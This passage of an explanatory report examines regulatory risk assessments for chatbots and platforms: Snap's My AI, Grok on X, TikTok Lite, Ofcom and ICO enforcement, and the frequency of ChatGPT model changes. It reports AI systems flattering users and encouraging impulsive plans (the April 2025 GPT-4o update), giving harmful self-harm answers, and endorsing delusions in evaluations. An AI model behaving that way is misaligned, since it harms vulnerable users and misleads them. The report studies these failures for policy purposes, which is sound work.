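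The ICO also reports no change to a feature that could affect users' dependence on My AI. Users who didn't pay for Snapchat+ could not remove the chatbot from the top of their chats. In the fifth DPIA, Snap treated this as a risk that people would wrongly assume the chatbot was using their data. A designer worried about lonely teenagers might instead have asked whether an "AI best friend" should always appear above their real friends.

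The ICO limited its decision to the DPIA and the duty to consult. It did not decide:

- whether Snap could lawfully keep conversations for as long as the user's account existed
- whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data
- whether Snap was right that people are "if anything" more guarded with My AI than with older search services
- whether My AI complied with data protection law in other respects

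Snap's view that people are more guarded with a chatbot seems doubtful. The ICO cited Snap's log of problems with My AI's answers as evidence that the chatbot was handling information about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation. But courts mainly ask whether a company made reasonable enquiries and used reasonable judgement. The ICO could therefore approve the DPIA because Snap had considered whether people are more guarded with a chatbot, without agreeing with its conclusion.

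The ICO worked from Snap's documents, letters and testimony, and it describes no test conversations with the chatbot. It made no finding on whether My AI had harmed anyone. The number of teenagers using My AI each day grew between March and September 2023, but the ICO blacked out the size of the increase in the public version.

### Grok and the missing assessment

X has built Grok into its social network in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and some used it to make images of children undressed or in sexual positions. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

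On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X completed a separate assessment and sent it to the Commission before releasing functions with a "critical impact" on those risks. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", but it has not yet found a breach.

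Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessments mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. X may have published a fourth since, because companies were releasing their 2026 reports as she wrote. X could also have sent the Commission a separate, unpublished assessment. The public record therefore strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that X released Grok's image tools without assessing them.

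Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and identified three variants of Grok. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have assessed it even if X argues that Grok is a separate product. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT will raise a similar question about whether ordinary conversation must be assessed, and the Commission's decision on Grok could help settle it.

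X did assess the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform. In one report, it called this a "highly adversarial area" but considered its controls adequate and classed the material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle contrasts this rating with what happened on the platform, but she doesn't say which year's report it comes from. The rating is easier to defend if X wrote the report before users could edit photos with Grok. She also thinks X took too narrow a view of protecting minors, treating it mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access. These measures do little for a child whose photo an adult uploads.

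The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its own case against X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks, search engines and some other services to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, as the Act requires. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

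On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI, which develops Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. It could still investigate X, and later that month it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This audit is closer to the unannounced checks at factories in Gujarat than to anything the ICO describes in the My AI case.

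On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X should have kept from them, and X fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It then set aside the children's duties, including the duty to assess risks to children, without making any findings on them. Ofcom is still investigating the illegal content assessment. As of 14 October it had not issued even provisional findings against X, and it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

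X restricted image editing in January, long before either regulator could reach a decision. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* attributes the change to mounting pressure, as California and other authorities had also opened inquiries. Ofcom called the restriction a "welcome development" and continued its investigation.

On 3 December, Vergnolle still considered the outcome of the Commission's case open. She argues that if regulators can't enforce the rules on child sexual abuse material, the most clearly illegal content, they will struggle to regulate addictive design. Because no law bans conversations that make a teenager feel understood, emotional dependence on a chatbot would be at least as hard to regulate.

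### Why TikTok Lite ended sooner

In 2024 TikTok lost a product within months because it had not completed the required risk assessment before launch. That spring it launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain, with a rewards programme that let users earn points by watching videos and exchange them for vouchers. The European Commission feared that the programme could be addictive, especially for children, and asked TikTok for the missing assessment.

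TikTok didn't provide the risk assessment for its TikTok Lite rewards programme on time. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it might suspend the programme across the EU. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

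The Commission could credibly threaten TikTok without proving that anyone had become addicted, because TikTok had released a feature with obvious risks and couldn't produce the risk assessment it should have done first. Because harm to chatbot users is so hard to measure, the ability to act without proving harm may be the most useful part of a duty to assess risks before launch.

But TikTok had little to lose, because the programme was new, ran in only two EU countries and was easy to separate from the main app. Grok has been part of X for years, and X would presumably fight much harder to keep it. The commitments closed the TikTok Lite case without a ruling that TikTok had broken the law, so the case set no precedent on what counts as a "critical impact".

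### How the cases score on the four tests

| Case | Did the assessment find the risk? | Did it change the product? | Did it reduce harm? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My AI | Only partly at launch; much better in the fifth version | A little, after the ICO intervened | Unknown | The ICO could; the public has only a redacted decision |
| Grok on X | Apparently not, in three annual reports | No; X acted under public and regulatory pressure | It did not prevent the harm | Partly; the annual reports are public, but a separate assessment may not be |
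| TikTok Lite | TikTok produced none on time | The missing assessment led to a withdrawal | Unknown, though EU users lost access to the rewards | They can see that the programme has gone, but not what TikTok knew |

These cases show how a duty to assess risks can work. No company stopped or delayed a launch because of its own risk assessment. The My AI and TikTok products changed after a regulator asked for the assessment, found it missing or inadequate, and threatened to stop the product. The duty gave the regulator something specific to demand, and the company had reason to believe the threat.

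The cases can't show how often this happens. Regulators investigate when they already suspect a problem, so their files overrepresent bad assessments. If a company's staff assessed a companion feature, decided it was too dangerous for teenagers and dropped it, the duty would have worked, but no regulator would open a case and the public would probably never hear of the feature.

Regulators also can't assume that a company will act on a risk it has written down. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says that Meta identified scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram as a risk, and that the risk then remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission provisionally considers both Meta's analysis and its countermeasures inadequate. Meta can still respond, and the case isn't about chatbots,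 but it suggests that a company can repeat an assessment every year without learning much from it.

### Ofcom's review of 104 assessments

In 2025 Ofcom collected 72 assessments of illegal content and 32 of risks to children, many more than the individual cases cover. They ran to more than 10,000 pages. Many companies had written thorough records, according to Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act*, though Ofcom also found "notable issues".

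Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that the regulator told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and that all 11 sent revised assessments or further information. If no platform submitted more than one assessment of each kind, these 11 are between 11% and 15% of the platforms that submitted assessments. This is a better guide to what is typical than the Grok case, but Ofcom did not choose the services at random, and the share depends on which concerns it counts as serious.

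Less serious faults were common. In 69 of the 104 assessments, the company didn't name the person responsible, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. In *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), Ofcom also asks companies to analyse their features better, show that their controls work and base their decisions on relevant evidence. The critics of the DSA reports had asked for much the same. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, objects in *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

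A low risk rating can save a company money, because the safety measures it needs under the Act depend partly on the risks it has identified. In one case, Ofcom thought that Snap's assessment of illegal content on Snapchat didn't accurately represent the risks. Ofcom had grounds to act, but it gave Snap a final chance to correct the assessment instead of opening a formal investigation, according to its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*. Snap improved the assessment, and Ofcom says the company must therefore put a broad range of safety measures in place.

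This was the second time Snap had substantially improved an assessment under threat of enforcement. Unlike the My AI correction prompted by the ICO, this one came with new duties, so it should have more effect. Ofcom hasn't reported whether the measures made Snapchat safer.

Companies that refuse to cooperate can be fined, but the amounts have been modest. The message board 4chan refused to give Ofcom its illegal content assessment or information about its revenue. Biometric Update's *One, two, Ofcom’s coming for you, three, four, EU’s enforcing more* reports a fine of £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports that Ofcom fined 4chan a total of £540,000 that year for several failures, including an inadequate assessment. It also reports a £600,000 fine for a pornography company that had no effective age checks and failed to answer an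 information request.

Ofcom's summaries of the review don't give separate results for chatbots. In *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms*, Green describes two cases against generative AI services, one about Grok and one about Joi.com, which Novi runs. Ofcom had also fined an AI "nudification" site for poor age checks, not for its risk assessment.

Many other chatbots may never have to send Ofcom an assessment. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. A companion app that does none of these and only talks privately with one user at a time could fall outside the Act, even though lonely teenagers may be most likely to depend on this kind of chatbot.

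For services that the Act does cover, Ofcom has started to ask about assessments closer to launch. In March, Ofcom (2026) complained that companies regularly release AI tools that children use while their parents don't know whether anyone has tested the tools for safety. It told platforms to notify it that they had assessed significant updates before releasing them. In October it opened a case about Instants, a disappearing-content feature that Instagram launched in May. *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (Fox, 2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether Meta adequately assessed the risks beforehand. Meta says that Instants has safeguards and that it briefed Ofcom before the launch, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*.

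The public can't see most of what Ofcom has read. When someone asked for Meta's assessments of risks to children, Ofcom replied that the law prohibits it from disclosing information it obtained about a business as a regulator, unless the business consents or an exception applies. Ofcom's *Meta’s children risk assessments*, the published reply, confirms only that it had not penalised Meta for failing to complete one. In April 2026, Ofcom expected that some of the most widely used social networks and search services would have to publish summaries later that year. The companies will write those summaries themselves, and parents will still be unable to compare them with the full assessments.

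## What audits under the UK Children's code changed

The ICO investigated My AI because it suspected a problem, but it can also audit companies without such a suspicion. Since September 2021, it has taken the fifteen standards of the Children's code into account when judging whether online services obey data protection law. By March 2023 it had audited ten services. It later started a larger programme for social media and video platforms, but completed no audits in the programme's first year. Most of the changes the ICO credits to the code came after letters, meetings and the prospect of bad publicity.

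### How an ICO audit works

The company usually agrees to the audit and its scope. ICO staff read the company's policies and its DPIA, interview the people who run the service, and compare what they find with the code's standards. They give an overall rating on a four-step scale from "high" to "very limited" assurance and rank their recommendations by urgency. The company says which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out, and the ICO checks progress some months later. The ICO normally publishes only a summary.

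This arrangement avoids the conflict of interest found in Gujarat and under the DSA, because the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor. The ICO can legally compel an audit, but it usually relies on consent, so companies can usually refuse. According to the ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025), an interim review by the regulator's own economists, the ICO invited two platforms to a voluntary audit of their recommender systems and both declined. They explained their systems in conversation instead, so the ICO had the companies' own account of their algorithms but no audit to test it.

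Published audits can also show other companies what the ICO expects, but only if those companies read them. The ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023) found that few people outside the regulator knew about its audit summaries, and recommended publicising them better.

### What the 2023 evaluation measured

The ICO's *Children's code research*, a web page that introduces the evaluation, reports that the ICO has assessed more than 50 organisations, audited ten and has 11 investigations open. The evaluators had counted 13 investigations when they drafted their report. Nine of the ten audits had taken place by September 2022, when Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO ready to enforce the Children's Code* covered the first year of enforcement. The evaluators said little about this work, citing legal sensitivities, so outsiders can't easily tell what the ten companies changed.

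The web page also reports that nearly half of the businesses in a survey felt they fully conformed with the code. IFF Research, a market research company, ran the survey between 31 August and 5 October 2022. It covered 407 businesses, 305 of them online through commercial panels and 102 by telephone. *An Industry Perspective on the Children’s code (Wave 3)* (2023), the company's report on the survey, gives the share as 46% in one paragraph and 44% in another, and the ICO uses 46%.

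Nobody checked these answers against the businesses' products, and the survey gives reason to doubt them. IFF Research showed the 336 businesses that had heard of the code a list of possible features, two of which were correct. Only two businesses picked both correct features and none of the wrong ones. This was a strict test. One correct answer was that the code draws on a UN convention, and a company can give children private accounts by default without knowing that. The person who answered may also not have been the one who handles compliance. Still, a business that doesn't know what the code contains is a poor judge of whether it conforms.

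The sample may also have missed businesses that the code covers. Businesses decided for themselves whether children might use their services, and those that thought not dropped out of the survey. Any that were wrong are probably the businesses least likely to conform. IFF Research couldn't correct for this because nobody had a full list of covered services. The ICO has since commissioned an estimate of how many there are, which it describes in *Information Society Services (ISS) research*.

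A separate ICO project on age checks looked more closely at how services assess risks to children, including in their DPIAs. The ICO's evaluators report that it found services were not adequately assessing or addressing those risks. This is hard to reconcile with nearly half of businesses conforming fully, since a proper DPIA is one of the code's fifteen standards.

The survey is more useful for showing how interest in the code changed over time. In autumn 2021, as the code's one-year transition period was ending, 41% of businesses said they had recently changed how they used children's data. A year later the figure was 27%. Some businesses had already finished their changes, but others told interviewers they felt no urgency. IFF Research thought the lack of penalties might explain this. Some of these businesses still had changes to make, unlike the factories in Bennear's study, which had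 probably run out of cheap improvements.

### Eight platforms that changed something

In April 2024 the ICO began its Children's code strategy, a two-year programme that first focused on 34 social media and video platforms. The ICO used 45 staff from 12 departments in the first year, equivalent to about 22 full-time staff. The staff opened accounts posing as children of different ages and recorded the settings and privacy information each child would see.

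The ICO then contacted 32 platforms, raised concerns with 17 and sent 24 formal requests for information. In August 2024 it gave five platforms eight weeks to comply with the law or justify what they were doing, according to the ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024). In March 2025 it published a table comparing named platforms, and some platforms made changes before the ICO had contacted them because they knew the table was coming.

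By the end of May 2025, eight platforms had changed something. The ICO's interim review breaks the results down by topic, and one platform can appear in several rows:

| Topic | Platforms engaged | Made changes | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems that show children harmful content or keep them online too long | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 | 7 |
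| Location sharing | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Under-13s and age checks | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The reviewers say that one of the four advertising changes and one of the four profile changes had nothing to do with the strategy.

The ICO had most success with settings that its staff could see from a test account and that a company could change without rebuilding its product. It had no success with recommender systems, although it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the personal data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos. A chatbot's memory and personality are more like a recommender system than a location setting, because they are hard to judge from outside and may be the reason people keep coming back. These results give little reason to expect that letters alone would make a company weaken a chatbot's memory or personality.

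Test accounts also misled the ICO at times. After talking to the platforms, its staff found that 13 already followed good practice on at least one topic, including ten that the ICO had rated amber or red on that topic. A full audit might have corrected such errors sooner and found problems that a test account can't reveal.

### Where the figure of 747,000 children comes from

The interim review estimates that the changes affected at least 747,000 UK children aged 3 to 17, or 6% of that age group. The ICO's economists based this on official population figures and an Ofcom survey of which social media children use. They estimated a minimum to avoid double-counting children who use more than one of the platforms.

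For example, suppose that 700,000 children use one platform and 400,000 use another. The changes reach at least 700,000 different children, which is the total if every child on the smaller platform also uses the larger one. They reach as many as 1.1 million if no child uses both.

The review's larger figure, up to 3 million, counts the users of each platform, so the same child can be counted more than once. It consists of 2 million child users of platforms that had made changes and 1 million of platforms that planned to. The ICO's *Children’s code strategy progress update* (2025) reports that the changes had affected over 3 million child users by October 2025. MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026) puts the total at close to 5 million by August 2026. Comparing these later totals with the 747,000 different children would greatly overestimate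 the progress since the review, because the 747,000 children and the first 2 million users come from the same set of changes.

None of these figures measures harm. A child counts as "affected" if they use a platform that changed something, even if the change made no difference to them. The video site Dailymotion, for instance, added a pop-up that appears before children upload a video and reminds them not to disclose personal information, but it didn't track how many users saw the pop-up. The reviewers say their estimate helps assess whether the risk of harm has fallen, but acknowledge that they have no evidence yet of how children experience the changes.

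Many children may never get the new protections because they have given a false age. In the ICO's 2022 survey of families, 39% of children said they had done this to get into a website, and half of parents said they had helped their child get around an age restriction. In a 2026 survey of more than 4,000 children and their parents, 52% of the children said they would try to bypass age checks (MLex, *Over half of children would bypass age checks*, 2026). A 14-year-old who has registered as an adult gets an adult's settings, and a chatbot that switches memory off only for accounts identified as belonging to minors would leave it on for that child.

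### How much of the change the code caused

The ICO has publicly claimed more for the code than its own evaluators could support. In the ICO's *Children are better protected online in 2022 than they were in 2021* (2022), the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, said that improvements since the code took effect "come as a result of the ICO's action". By then Instagram had introduced tools for parents, YouTube had turned off autoplay by default for 13- to 17-year-olds, and TikTok had made the accounts of under-16s private. Six months later the evaluators wrote that it was "impossible to know" how far the code had caused such changes. They pointed to enforcement by other European regulators and to political pressure after the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified about Facebook in the US Senate.

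The ICO's *Improving online privacy for up to 11.7 million children* (2026) says that X stopped showing adverts to under-18s as a "direct result" of the regulator's intervention. But X had told the interim reviewers that it would have made this change anyway, to match its global policy. X also stopped letting under-18s share their precise location, and couldn't say whether it would have done so without the ICO.

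The other two companies that the ICO's reviewers interviewed gave the regulator more credit. Dailymotion said its changes took only a few hours of staff time and that it hadn't thought of them before talking to the ICO. Yubo, a social app, said that the ICO's questions made it write down its processes and that it found improvements as a result, as the theory of self-assessment predicts. Yubo also said that the paperwork took time away from other compliance work. All three companies had reason to be polite, because they were talking to their own regulator for a report that named them.

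Steve Wood's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), for the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics, covers a longer period. Wood counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, when the code's transition period ended. He relied largely on company announcements, so his count doesn't measure how well the changes worked, and a new help page can count as much as a new default setting. Wood was also a deputy commissioner at the ICO while it was writing the code, so he is not a complete outsider.

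The timing fits the code better than some rival explanations. TikTok announced its private accounts in January 2021 and Google announced its changes that August, so neither was reacting to Haugen's testimony in October. But other pressures were already growing, such as European regulators' work on children's data, so a peak in 2021 doesn't show that the code was the cause.

Comparing countries is a better test, because worldwide publicity can't easily explain why a platform would protect British teenagers more than teenagers elsewhere. One respondent to the ICO's consultation cited research by Fairplay, an American campaign group, which found that British teenagers had higher standards of privacy than many of their counterparts abroad. This is some of the best evidence that British or European rules mattered, although it doesn't separate the code's effect from that of the data protection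 law behind it. When a company applies a change worldwide, as some did, there is no unaffected country to compare against. In those cases the code may have helped far more children than the ICO counts.

The code probably led some companies to change default settings sooner than they otherwise would have. There is much less evidence that audits had this effect, because the ICO carried out so few and neither its evaluators nor Wood measured the audits' effects separately.

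### 5Rights' criticism and the ICO's reply

The children's rights group 5Rights thinks the code works when the ICO enforces it, but that the ICO has enforced it too little. 5Rights' founder, Baroness Kidron, proposed the legal amendment that led to the code, so the group isn't neutral. In *ICO research illustrates risk to children’s data*, 5Rights complained that the ICO had announced investigations into 11 services without naming them. In *Five years of the Children’s Code*, it asks the ICO to make clear what it finds, what it tells companies to change and whether they do so. It also wants Parliament to write the code into primary legislation. Citing Wood's research, it warns that some companies are moving from default protections to tools that children or parents must switch on.

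The ICO's main reply, in its 2023 evaluation, was that regulation ranges from advice and audits to warnings and fines, and that it was still working through the early stages. It also had to settle basic questions first, such as which services the code covers and how they should check ages. This defence was reasonable in 2023, when the ICO had been enforcing a new kind of code for about eighteen months. But businesses were already telling its researchers that they were in no hurry because nobody had been punished, which supports 5Rights' criticism.

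Large fines followed, though slowly. In April 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for letting up to 1.4 million UK children under 13 use its platform. TikTok appealed, and the case reached the Upper Tribunal in May 2026, according to the ICO's *Objective 1*. DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for using children's data unlawfully, and fined Reddit £14.47 million for similar failings. The ICO had announced both investigations less than a year earlier, so it can act faster than it did at first.

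The ICO has also become more open. 5Rights itself welcomed the decision to name TikTok, Reddit and Imgur when the ICO opened those investigations. In its *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026), the ICO cited the Reddit and MediaLab fines and told platforms to be ready to "demonstrate" how they keep out children who are too young. In August it extended the strategy by six months, and it was still considering action against six high-risk services over age checks. The final review has not appeared. *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (Howse, 2026) reports that the ICO plans to publish findings on the strategy's impact this winter. The interim reviewers hoped to commission outside researchers to survey children and parents for the final review, if the budget allowed.

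### Whether the ICO has audited a chatbot

The ICO has not announced a Children's code audit of a chatbot. It had finished nine of its first ten audits before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An older companion app could have been among them, but nothing in the evaluation suggests that one was. The ICO's later strategy began with social media and video platforms and then expanded to mobile games. Its investigation of My AI, which was a dispute over a document, is the closest the ICO has come to auditing a chatbot under the code.

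In October 2026 the ICO reported progress with ten leading AI developers. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, writes that the developers changed their data practices. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, describes only commitments to improve, which the developers made after the ICO called for evidence. Neither report describes an audit against the code's fifteen standards.

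Children have taken up AI chatbots faster than the regulator has responded. Eight in ten UK children use them, compared with two-thirds of adults, and some turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The code was written with other services in mind, but its standards on default settings, DPIAs and the best interests of the child would suit chatbots reasonably well. An ICO auditor could ask a company why its chatbot's memory is on by default for a 13-year-old and what the company knew about the risks when it chose that setting.

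### The American copies

California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022 that drew heavily on the British code. A company would have had to write a DPIA before offering a new online feature that children were likely to use. The DPIA would have had to cover, among other things, whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and the company would have had to plan how to reduce the risks it found. The state's attorney general could demand to see the DPIA. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued to stop the law.

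In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that the assessment duty probably violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, including the right not to speak. The judges reasoned that California was compelling companies to give opinions on what might harm children and pushing them to censor material on the state's behalf. They said the state could have restricted speech less by, for example, encouraging voluntary content filters and educating parents. The court kept the assessment duty on hold and sent most of the other provisions back to the lower court, which blocked the whole act for a second time in March 2025. California appealed. Both rulings were preliminary, so they applied only while the case continued.

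Maryland passed a similar law in 2024 but tied its assessments to how companies use children's data and design their products. This wording may be easier to defend because it doesn't require companies to judge whether content is harmful. The deadline for the first assessments of existing products was April 2026. NetChoice challenged this law too, in February 2025.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could cause particular trouble for chatbot assessments. Usage figures, such as how many minors have memory switched on, are facts. But a state that asks whether the chatbot's replies might make a lonely child more dependent is asking for an opinion about the effect of words, which looks more like the duty the court blocked. California's SB 1119, which requires assessments of companion chatbots, could face the same objection. A state might avoid it by demanding only usage figures and test results, but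 then the company would no longer have to say what it thinks they mean for children.

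## How fast chatbots change and what a yearly assessment misses

A risk assessment describes a product as it was on one date. A textile plant's drains may change little in a year, but a chatbot company can replace its model overnight. If OpenAI completes its first DSA assessment of ChatGPT in January 2027, the next may not be due until January 2028. How much of the first assessment will still be true by then depends on how often ChatGPT changes and how many of those changes affect its risks.

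### Twelve months of changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* often contain several entries a week. Between 31 October 2025 and 30 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the default model for free users six times and changed the existing default another five times.

| Default model for free users | Announced | Altered in place | Replaced after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 12 November 2025 | No | 4 weeks |
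| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 December 2025 | 22 January, 10 February | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 | 16 March | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 28 May, 24 June | 13 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 August 2026 | No | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 October 2026 | No | Still in use on 30 October |

That is a change about every five weeks, and no default model lasted much longer than three months. The notes may be incomplete, because OpenAI's Urdu version, *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, lists the launch of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and the English page does not.

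Most other entries have little to do with safety, such as flashcards or a new way to pay in Vietnam. But OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's memory at least six times and its voice feature at least ten times. These are some of the changes most likely to affect a lonely or distressed user:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Possible effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | ChatGPT starts estimating which users are under 18 | Could protect children who gave a false age, if the estimate is right |
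| 7 May | Adults can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if a conversation suggests a serious risk of suicide | Could bring help sooner |
| 4 June | Memory starts updating itself, and paying users get twice the capacity | Could deepen attachment, or give ChatGPT useful context in a crisis |
| 8 July | New voice models can listen and speak at the same time | Could make ChatGPT feel more like a person |
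| August | Free users get unlimited text chats | Removes a limit on how long they can talk |
| 28 October | ChatGPT's "dots", agents that work between conversations, start texting some paying American adults unprompted | Lets the product start the conversation |

Release notes seldom show whether a new model is riskier. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer unnecessary caveats. Most people would welcome that, but a caveat may matter to someone in distress. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which may have made conversations easier to leave. In June it changed GPT-5.5 Instant to adapt more when users push back on an answer. That helps someone planning a holiday, but a safety tester would want to know how the model responds when a user is defending a delusion.

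OpenAI generally keeps an old model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor, so an auditor who arrives a year after an assessment probably cannot use the assessed model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans, and that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

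OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after users complained publicly. The Decoder (2025) reported that by 29 April OpenAI had restored the older version for free users and expected to finish restoring it for paying users the same day. OpenAI blamed its training, which had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. Users may well give a thumbs up when ChatGPT calls their bad business plan brilliant, which trains the model to praise more bad plans.

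OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI released the update based on the other results.

OpenAI almost certainly knew about the risk when it released a sycophantic model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its "Model Spec", the written rules for how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy.

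The faulty version was live for about four days, so someone who tested ChatGPT on one randomly chosen day in 2025 would have had about a 1% chance of encountering it. A yearly report would have described it months after it was gone. Releases of this kind were not rare, as Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had by then received five major updates since its launch.

Complaints worked much faster than an assessment could have, but they worked because the flattery was obvious. If an update made isolated teenagers slightly more attached to ChatGPT, they would have little reason to complain, and OpenAI might never have a reason to withdraw the update.

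### The same questions for successive versions

To learn whether a new version is safer than an old one, someone has to give both the same test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that had simulated a 13-year-old on YouTube, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-4o and to GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them, compared with 52 for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note to a user's parents, but GPT-5 wrote one. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 was also more likely to continue risky conversations.

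A gap of 11 answers is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. If the two models were equally risky and their answers were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time. The test does give reason to doubt that GPT-5 was safer on these subjects, as many people would expect a newer model to be.

By the time the findings appeared in October, OpenAI had changed GPT-5 again. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that was meant to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI ran the same tests on the August and October versions and published the share of answers that met its standards:

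| Test | GPT-5, 15 August 2025 | GPT-5, 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

An assessment of GPT-5 finished in September would have been badly out of date within weeks, this time because it would have overstated the risk. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, and they don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But the company had little reason to exaggerate how badly its August model did. It also disclosed that the mental health and emotional reliance tests didn't exist when it launched that model, so even a diligent assessor using the company's August results would have found no figure for the risk that this update later reduced so much.

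Later versions changed less. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in simulated conversations. It scored somewhat worse on emotional reliance, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says that small improvements make a big difference when hundreds of millions of people use a model every day. Small declines must also matter at that scale.

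Independent researchers have also found large improvements. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how five models handle mental health crises, found that GPT-5 nano was significantly safer than GPT-4o mini, though both are compact models, not the ones most people talk to in ChatGPT.

The most realistic test is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them with GPT-4o, from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave newer and older models each stretch up to a message from the user and had each model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

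GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviours in 32.3% of its replies, its successor GPT-4o in 50.3%, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Across all the companies' models, Moore and colleagues found no reliable link between a later release date and better behaviour.

These percentages are much higher than they would be for typical users, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. The automated judge also matched human ratings only 77.9% of the time. Neither problem explains why GPT-4o did so much worse than the models before and after it, since the researchers tested them all on the same conversations with the same judge.

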